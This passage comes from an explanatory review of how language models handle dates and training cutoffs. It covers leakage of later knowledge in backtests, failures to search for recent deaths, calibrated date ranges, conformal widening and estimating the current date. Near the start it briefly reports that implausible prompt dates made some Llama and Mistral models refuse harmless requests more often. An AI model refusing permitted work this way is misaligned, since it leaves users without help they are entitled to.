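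The exact day mattered too. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points of accuracy when told the date was 17 January 3846, but none when told it was 14 July of that year. Some of the implausible dates also made the Llama models and Mistral refuse harmless requests more often.

Most users will never encounter this problem, because no date between 2024 and 2026 caused a significant loss compared with the researchers' standard date. The date 1 January 1970, which a computer with a faulty clock may report, had no more effect than a random date.

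### Asking for an answer from an earlier date

To backtest a model's forecasts fairly, researchers need it to ignore what it learned about later events. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of question to test whether a prompt with an earlier cutoff can achieve this.

The first kind, with 675 questions, asks directly about a fact that changed, such as who is president of the United States. The second asks for the meanings of 303 words that are new or have changed meaning. For a cutoff around 2010, the correct meaning of "TikTok" is the sound of a clock. The third kind, with 689 questions, depends on a later event that the question does not mention. For a cutoff in 2018, the correct year for the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, because nobody knew then that a pandemic would delay them by a year.

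The table shows how often the prompt succeeded, averaged over two wordings. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 are reasoning models.

| Model | Changed facts | Changed meanings | Indirect consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 57% | 14% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89% | 59% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 67% | 71% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 usually gave the older answer to a direct question but rarely accounted for the indirect consequences of not knowing about a later event. The reasoning models handled these consequences much better, probably because they could first work out what people knew at the time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that adding a recall step to the prompt also helped most with indirect consequences.

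The scores probably overstate how well the prompts work. Questions about facts and consequences offered only two answers, one from before the cutoff and one from after it, so a model could succeed by picking the one that seemed to fit the prompt. For word meanings, any movement towards the older meaning, however small, counted as a success, so random changes in wording could pass about half the time.

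In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models without offering them an older answer. In one task, they checked that a model could give the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster. They then told it to assume that the current date was before the event and asked again. If it still gave the exact date, they counted this as leakage, meaning the use of information from after the assumed date.

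The table shows the leakage rates when the assumed date was seven days and one year before the event.

| Model | Date only | Told not to use later information | Asked to check its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% and 12% | 38% and 4% | 34% and 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% and 28% | 27% and 2% | 3% and 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% and 86% | 98% and 72% | 20% and 4% |

Leakage was nearly always higher when the assumed date was close to the event. An explicit instruction helped GPT-4o and Claude but made little difference to Gemini, which improved only after a second prompt with instructions to check its answer.

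The wording of the questions could explain some of the leakage. In one published example, the model is told to assume that it is 28 January 2012 and asked when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground. The past tense is correct here because the ship ran aground on 13 January. In questions about events after the assumed date, the same wording contradicts that date, and the model has to follow either the date or the question.

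Questions about share prices avoid this problem, since asking for a forecast does not reveal the outcome. Liu and colleagues asked for the price of large technology companies' shares a year after the assumed date, and counted a forecast within 3% of the real price as leakage. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information reduced its leakage from 87% to 7%, but increased the average difference between its forecasts and those of human analysts from $72 to $491. The instruction removed the suspiciously accurate forecasts without producing sensible ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better. Its leakage fell from 36% to 6%, and its average difference from the analysts rose only from $78 to $85.

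The models did worst when Liu and colleagues asked for notable research papers published before a certain date. With every prompt, at least 38% of the real papers the models named were too new. A model may learn a famous paper's content much better than its publication date. All these models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Knowledge that still shapes the answer

The test by Qian and colleagues showed that a model told to answer as of an earlier date can stop claiming knowledge that still influences its answers. Jia's *HindsightBench* tests for this kind of influence without asking models what they know.

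Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the US economy, containing only figures that were public at the time. For each month, a model wrote eight ideas for trades, each with a prediction that the market would rise or fall. Jia used four versions of the prompt:

- the data with the date and some background information
- the data with only the date
- the data with neither
- the data with a false date

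The main measure is how much more often a model predicts a fall for 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, than for 36 months from calm years. Suppose a model that sees the date predicts a fall in 60% of its ideas for the crisis months and 30% for the calm ones, a gap of 30 points. If those figures are 40% and 35% without the date, the gap is 5 points, so the date adds 25 points.

Telling models the date had a clear effect on all six models from 2026 and on four of the five from 2025. It had no clear effect on the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. For Qwen3.6-27B, it added 19.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 28.5).

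False dates had a large effect too. When Jia sorted Claude Haiku 4.5's predictions by the false dates in its prompts, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger than when he sorted them by the true dates. A false date of October 2008 can make a model's predictions more pessimistic even if the data come from a quiet year. In the experiments on verb tense, however, a year in the prompt often didn't change the model's verbs.

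This does not prove that the models recalled what the market did next. Some of the effect may come from what people already knew, since a well-informed person in October 2008 would also have expected falling prices. The effect is still a problem for anyone testing how well a model reads economic data, because the label on the data affects the forecast.

Asking a model what it remembers would not have revealed which models had this problem. Llama 3.1 70B could recall market movements up to its reported cutoff, but adding the date had no clear effect on its predictions. Qwen3.6-27B could work out the date of unlabeled data in only 9% of months, yet its predictions changed when the prompt included the date.

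Removing the date is not always enough to close the gap. For GPT-5.4-mini, the background information added 19.4 points to the gap, while the date added 14.4. The measurements also depend on the numerical precision at which the model runs. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a higher precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 to 5.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

### Changes that a request does not mention

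A model that knows the date and has web search can look up what has happened since its cutoff. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether models do so when a request gives no hint that something has changed. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. A user could ask directly whether Hoare is alive, or could ask for veteran British computer scientists to write a new foreword for a book, which is an indirect request. An answer to the indirect request is wrong if it recommends Hoare.

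The researchers used 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from public office between February and June 2026, after the reported cutoffs of all eight models. They kept an indirect request only if the model, without web search, recommended the person in all three attempts. If the model left the person out once it could search, it had probably found the news. Because of this selection, the scores cover only requests on which a model would fail without searching, so they are not error rates for everyday use.

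In one of the two setups, all models used the same search tool and the same system prompt. The prompt included the date, the model's cutoff, and an instruction to search before answering questions that might depend on recent events. The table shows the results for deaths in this setup. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does before answering.

| Model | Direct question, high | Indirect request, low | Indirect request, high |
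|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 35.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.5% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

The models almost always found a death when asked about it, but they often recommended the dead person when the request didn't raise the question. This happened with the companies' own search tools as well as in the researchers' setup. With the companies' tools, accuracy on deaths was typically 27.5 points lower for indirect requests than for direct questions, even at high effort. For people who had left office, the difference was 15 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office more readily because officeholders change routinely.

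Most failures occurred because the models didn't search. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of the indirect requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it ran at least two searches, it answered 79% and 78% correctly, respectively. More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to search for the change. Across the seven models tested at both effort levels, failures without a relevant search fell by an average of 28.9 percentage points at high effort, and accuracy rose by 28.1.

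An obvious remedy is to tell the model to verify every fact its answer relies on. Phukan and colleagues expect this to help but did not test it, and they note that it could be expensive. For a list of five speakers, the model would have to check that each one is alive and available, then repeat the checks for every replacement. Users can prompt some of these checks with a follow-up question, such as "Are all of these people still alive?" The high scores on direct questions suggest that a model with web search would then catch most of its mistakes.

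## Getting dates and cutoffs as calibrated ranges

Even a model with a good prompt will be unsure of many dates. Survey researchers have tried to get more accurate dates from people by changing how they ask, and psychologists have asked for a range instead of a single answer. Researchers have tried only some of these methods on language models.

### Landmark events

A landmark event is one whose date people know well enough to place other events before or after it. Loftus and Marburger (1983), in *Since the eruption of Mt. St. Helens, has anyone beaten you up?*, tested landmarks in five experiments with 1,694 people. They wanted a cheaper alternative to bounded recall, which requires an earlier interview with the same person.

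Mount St. Helens had its first major eruption on 18 May 1980. Six months later, Loftus and Marburger asked 144 people whether they had been victims of theft, robbery or assault. Of those asked about "the last 6 months", 9.2% reported a crime, compared with 1.5% of those asked about the time since the eruption. Only eight people reported a crime, but the larger experiments had results in the same direction. In the last experiment, interviewers telephoned 720 people and used three wordings, all covering about six months.

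| Wording | People who reported a crime |
|---|---|
| During the last 6 months | 8.3% |
| Since a specific date, such as 16 December | 6.3% |
| Since New Year's Day | 3.3% |

A landmark reduced the number of reports more than an ordinary date did. Nobody compared these crimes with police records, so the lower number may not be more accurate. However, one experiment included an event with a known date, the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran a few weeks before the eruption. When the question mentioned the eruption instead of a number of months, 23% of people changed their answer from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. Everyone answered the eruption question second, so some of the improvement may come from a second chance to think.

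Loftus and Marburger suggest that people find it easier to say which of two events came first than to judge how long ago something happened. Language models may be better at dating than ordering, at least when they answer immediately. In Wallat and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was much better at dating single events than at ordering two events a year apart. Asking a model whether something happened before or after the fall of the Berlin Wall could therefore work worse than asking for the year.

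Landmarks might also help if the prompt asked a model to list related events with well-known dates before dating the event in question. No published study appears to have tested this. The method would fail if the model misdated the landmarks, a risk that Loftus and Marburger also raise for people.

### Event history calendars

An event history calendar shows a person's homes, jobs and other activities on parallel timelines. In *The Integration of a Computer Assisted Interviewing Event History Calendar*, Belli (2005) explains that remembering one job helps people recall the next, and remembering a move helps them recall a change of job around the same time.

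Interviewers also use the calendar to check dates against each other. The calendar in *Assessing the feasibility of a life history calendar*, a study of older South Africans, already showed three public landmarks, including Nelson Mandela's death in December 2013. If a woman said her husband died in March 2015 and she had an HIV test in April 2015, the interviewer could ask whether she was tested the month after he died. If not, the interviewer corrected the calendar.

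Belli describes a 1998 experiment that randomly assigned 616 people to a calendar interview or a standard list of questions. The researchers compared people's answers about 1996 with what the same people had said a year earlier. The share who reported moving house was 6.2 percentage points lower than in the earlier answers with the question list, and 1.6 points lower with the calendar. Of 23 measures, the calendar gave better answers on 12 and the question list on one.

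*Event history calendars and question list surveys* reports that, in the same experiment, the calendar also led to more overreporting of jobs and of new household members. Yet the shares of people with no job, one job or several jobs almost exactly matched the earlier answers. These results can both be true if the jobs that some people added offset the jobs that others forgot.

The computer version of the calendar marks contradictions in red, such as being employed and unemployed at the same time. This check would be the easiest part to use with models, because an ordinary program can do it. If a model dates a company's founding to 1998 and its first product to 1996, the program can flag the conflict and prompt the model for both dates again. It cannot determine which date is wrong, and it will not detect an error that shifts every date by the same amount.

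No published study appears to have given a model a full calendar interview. The closest evidence is a test by Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, in which reasoning models could write down each president's term before sorting the list and made no mistakes.

### Asking people for a range

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for low and high estimates of facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People chose the two estimates so that they were, for example, 80% sure the answer lay between them. The ranges contained the answer much less often than that, and some were only 40% as wide as they should have been, which is like giving a 20-year range instead of a 50-year one.

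Expertise does not fix overconfident ranges. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. They compared information technology professionals with students on questions about the industry and about the students' university. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed about as often.

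How you ask for a range makes some difference. Soll and Klayman got better-calibrated ranges by asking people separately for a date the event almost certainly came after, a date it almost certainly came before, and a date it was equally likely to fall before or after. People may draw on different knowledge for each question.

Another method is to ask for the probability last. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then said how sure they were. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which was too low but better than in earlier studies.

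A third format divides the whole period into parts, such as decades, and people give a probability for each. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so people cannot ignore the unlikely decades. In experiments, this format produced ranges that contained the correct answer more often than direct requests for a 90% range did.

### Scoring a range

To compare these methods, researchers need a score that takes both width and misses into account. The interval score does this, and lower scores are better:

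score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

α is the allowed probability that the range misses the true value. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each year of a miss adds ten points to the score, and lower scores are better. Suppose an event happened in 1987. The range 1990 to 1994 is four years wide and misses by three years, so it scores 4 + 10 × 3 = 34. The range 1980 to 2000 contains the true year, so it scores only its width, 20. The wider range is better here, but 1900 to 2020 would score 120.

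The score rewards ranges that match the model's actual uncertainty. Moving the lower end one year earlier always adds one point for width, but removes ten penalty points if the event happened before the range began. The change improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an early date is above 10%. The same applies at the upper end, so the best 80% range leaves a 10% chance on each side.

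Those two ends are the 10th and 90th percentiles. A user can ask the model for them directly, along with the median, the year that the event is equally likely to have come before or after.

### The ranges that models give

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for medians and 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the confirmed death toll of an air crash by October 2025. The models could search an archive of news articles. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%.

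When the prompt asked for a range without stating a probability, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2% and its interval score became much worse. This does not contradict the result for experts who gave their probability last, because the models never gave a probability.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found much lower coverage. The researchers asked 11 models for 95% ranges on population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Between 9% and 44% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. The questions were probably harder, because the researchers had calculated the answers from raw data and the exact figures did not appear in published sources. The models also had no search tool in the main experiment.

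The two studies differ on whether more reasoning helps. In *QuantSightBench*, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not improve GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit across nine models. One possible reason for the difference is that *QuantSightBench* gave the models background information in this comparison, so they had more to reason about.

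Asking a model for near-certainty seems to be a poor way to get a wide range. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate orders of magnitude, such as for the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time, and coverage barely changed as the requested probability rose from 90% to 99.8%. In *QuantSightBench*, three models gave wider ranges when asked for more certainty, but the gap between requested and actual coverage grew. For dates, asking for an 80% range is probably better than asking for a 99% range, though the answer will still need checking.

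### Repeating and rewording the question

Asking the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, a good sign that it had not learned the date. With more answers, a program can sort the dates and use the 10th and 90th percentiles as the ends of an 80% range.

A model's answers may agree and still be wrong. After instruction training, OLMo 2 named 2023 as the current year in response to ten wordings of the question. Someone who estimated uncertainty from the spread of those answers in 2026 would find none, even though the year was wrong. Varied answers suggest that a model doesn't know the date, but identical answers are weaker evidence that it does.

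Asking a model for a range several times can also improve the ranges. Epstein and colleagues propose that each range reflects only part of the uncertainty in what the model has learned, and that this part varies between attempts. They call this a perception tunnel.

For example, suppose what a model has learned supports every date between 1980 and 2000 equally, but each time it answers, it uses only a random ten-year part of that period. If the part is 1983 to 1993, its 80% range is 1984 to 1992, which leaves out one year at each end. Every range is eight years wide, so it has only a 40% chance of containing the true date.

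Averaging many such ranges would give 1986 to 1994, which is still eight years wide. Epstein and colleagues instead take the 10th percentile of all the lower ends and the 90th percentile of all the upper ends. In this example, this gives 1982 to 1998, which has the correct 80% chance of containing the truth. They prove that the method works whenever their assumptions hold, and report that it reduces overconfidence when the requested probability is high.

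The theory would also explain why coverage barely rises with the requested probability. If each part contains 65% of the total probability, a 90% range should have 58.5% coverage (0.9 × 65%), and even a 100% range could not exceed 65%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. These results roughly fit the theory, but a model that gives similar ranges whatever the prompt says would produce the same pattern.

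Rewording the question tests whether the answer depends on how someone asks. Wallat and colleagues used a program to generate rewordings. If a model answers "1987" to one version and "about 30 years ago" to another, a program can convert the second answer into a calendar year and include both in the range. The conversion requires the current year, and using the wrong one would make consistent answers look inconsistent.

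### Reading probabilities over years

A program that can read a model's next-token probabilities can estimate the probability of each year without asking for a range. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the year of an event:

| Year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 30% |
| 1988 | 25% |
| 1986 | 15% |
| 1990 | 12% |
| 1985 | 8% |
| All others | 10% |

To build an 80% range, the program adds up the probabilities of the years, from most to least likely, until the total exceeds 80%. The first three years total 70%, and 1990 brings the sum to 82%. The range therefore runs from 1986 to 1990, which includes 1989 even though it was not one of the four years added.

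Epstein and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on their questions about orders of magnitude.

| Requested probability | Coverage of the range the model wrote | Coverage of the range from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The probabilities gave much better coverage. The interval score, which accounts for both coverage and width, improved for the 95% and 99% ranges but got worse for the 90% ranges.

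The probability of a year can be harder to get than that of the short whole numbers in that test. A model may write "1987" as two tokens, such as "198" and "7", so the program has to multiply their probabilities. If "198" has a probability of 60%, and "7" has a probability of 50% after "198", the probability of "1987" is 30%. Many companies also show probabilities for only a few of the most probable tokens, or for none.

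*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* tested models on facts with known dates. It put different times before the same statement and checked whether the model gave a correct time a higher probability than an incorrect one. For the statement that Barack Obama was president of the United States, 2012 should get a higher probability than 1998. The test covered years, months and exact days. Researchers could use the same comparisons to give each year a probability and form a range, but they would still have to check how often such ranges contain the correct year.

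Post-training can make these probabilities misleading, because a high probability can reflect the training examples instead of good evidence about the date. Instruction training made OLMo 2 assign a much higher probability to its top answer for the current year, but the years in the training examples largely determined that answer.

### Widening ranges with known dates

Conformal calibration, the most effective correction so far, uses questions with known answers to measure how much wider a model's ranges need to be. It does not require the model to judge its own uncertainty well.

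For dates, a researcher first asks for an 80% range for each of several events whose dates are known. A program then measures how far each true date lies outside the range. If the date is inside, the program records the distance to the nearer end as a negative number. Suppose nine events give these results, in years and in order:

−4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 15

Only four of the nine ranges contain the true date. The program adds one to the number of events and takes 80% of the total, which gives 8, so it uses the eighth result, 6, as the correction. It then moves both ends of every new range outwards by six years. The range 1990 to 1994 becomes 1984 to 2000, which contains the true date, 1987, and lowers the interval score from 34 to 16.

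The method works because a new event of the same kind is equally likely to take any of ten places among the nine old results. It has an 80% chance of landing in one of the first eight, where the wider range always contains its date. This is true however overconfident the model is, but a very overconfident model will get very wide ranges.

With only nine known dates, the true coverage after widening still depends on which nine events the researcher chose. It varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 99 known dates, the standard deviation falls to about 4 points.

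Adding the same number of years to every range works poorly if some events are much harder to date than others. Hobor and colleagues instead divide each error by the width of the model's range, so uncertain answers get a larger correction. If the resulting factor is 1.5, a best guess of 1992 with a four-year range becomes 1992 plus or minus six years, and an answer with a 40-year range becomes plus or minus 60 years.

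Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, tested conformal calibration on the dates of 6,000 artworks made between 1401 and 2000, with 500 from each half-century. Pretrained models turned the images into lists of numbers, and a separate program learned to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each artwork's date from those numbers. For the three models trained on both images and text, the 80% ranges, which run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, contained 58% to 64% of the true dates. After calibration widened the ranges, they contained 80% to 82%.

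The ranges had to become much wider. With CLIP, one of the three models, the average width rose from 178 to 235 years, but the interval score improved from 330 to 309. A program that ignored the images and always gave the same 448-year range had a coverage of 82.5% but a worse score of 514.

The correct overall coverage also hid large differences between centuries. The table shows the results after widening for SigLIP2, another of the three models.

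| Date of the artwork | Average dating error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1401–1500 | +87.4 years | 60.0% |
| 1501–1600 | +66.5 years | 78.0% |
| 1601–1700 | +32.2 years | 90.8% |
| 1701–1800 | −32.5 years | 95.4% |
| 1801–1900 | −43.7 years | 90.2% |
| 1901–2000 | −69.0 years | 73.1% |

The program dated old works too late and recent works too early, as the reconstruction hypothesis predicts for uncertain dates. The error changes direction around 1700, the middle of the period the training data covers. Researchers could fix this by widening the ranges separately for each predicted century. They cannot use the true century, because they do not know it for a new artwork.

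A language model's ranges for historical events could have the same problem. If the known dates come from famous events, the correction will be too small for obscure ones. If they come from events well before the cutoff, the correction may be too small for the last few months before it, which the training data cover thinly. The events with known dates therefore need to resemble those with unknown dates in age, subject and fame.

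The table compares the tests of models' ranges.

| Subject of the ranges | Stated probability | Coverage | Coverage after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities in the news | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | Not tested |
| Population statistics | 95% | 9–44% | Close to 95% in most cases |
| Orders of magnitude | 99% | About 65% | About 99% |
| Dates of artworks | 80% | 58–64% | 80–82% |

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used conformal methods to put ranges around the ratings that models give to texts. On two sets of summaries, coverage was initially between 83% and 88%, and adjusting the ends of the ranges raised it above the 90% target.

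Only the artwork study measured ranges for dates, and its ranges came from a program trained for the task, not from a language model's written answers. No published study appears to have measured how often the ranges that language models give for historical events contain the true date. Based on the other tests, those ranges would probably be too narrow and conformal calibration would probably help, but the tests cannot show by how much.

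### Estimating today's date without a clock

A model without a clock can still estimate today's date from its training. Suppose the last month that its training data cover well is June 2025. The estimate needs three assumptions:

- the training data end 0 to 6 months after the last well-covered month
- the developer releases the model 3 to 9 months after the data end
- someone is using the model 0 to 12 months after its release

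Adding the shortest, middle and longest gaps gives the earliest, middle and latest dates.

| Step | Earliest | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last well-covered month | June 2025 | June 2025 | June 2025 |
| End of the training data | June 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Release | September 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Today | September 2025 | September 2026 | September 2027 |

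The best guess for today's date is September 2026, with limits of September 2025 and September 2027. Dates near the limits are unlikely, because all three gaps would have to be near their shortest or all near their longest. If the gaps are independent and every length in each gap's range is equally likely, there is an 83% chance that today is between March 2026 and March 2027. The chance that the year is 2025 is about 2%, compared with 76% for 2026 and 22% for 2027.

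A model that gives its cutoff year as the current year would therefore nearly always be wrong. If someone uses this model in December 2026, the answer "2025" is off by a year. Scored as an 80% range from January to December 2025, where lower scores are better, it gets 11 points for its width in months plus 10 for each of the 12 months it misses by, or 131 in total. The range from March 2026 to March 2027 contains the correct date, so it gets only the 12 points for its width.

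Refusing to answer avoids a false statement but doesn't help with questions that depend on the date. With 2026 as its best guess for the current year, the model can work out that the Nobel Peace Prize of five years ago was the 2021 prize. If the answer includes the assumption that the year is 2026, the user can correct it.

The assumptions are rough, and some models do not fit them. For seven models that Jia tested, the end of the training data or the reported cutoff was between one month before and nine months after the last month for which the model recalled market outcomes. Only three were within the assumed range of 0 to 6 months. Using −1 to 9 months instead would move the best guess only to October 2026, but would widen the range to August 2025 through December 2027. Gemini 3 was released more than ten months after its pretraining data ended, which is also longer than the gap assumed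 in the estimate.

*QuantSightBench* offers a weak check on the total gap. All the models in the study had documented cutoffs before September 2025, more than half a year before the study came out in April 2026. This is consistent with the estimated gap of 3 to 21 months. However, Qin and Andriushchenko deliberately chose models with early cutoffs, so their sample is weak evidence of the typical gap.

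Developers could make the estimate much more precise by including the release date in the chat template, which stays correct as time passes, unlike a fixed "current date". With a release date of March 2026, the first two assumptions would no longer matter, and the range would narrow from two years to one, March 2026 to March 2027. A dated document in the conversation can narrow it further. If a user pastes in an email from November 2026, today is almost certainly no earlier than that.
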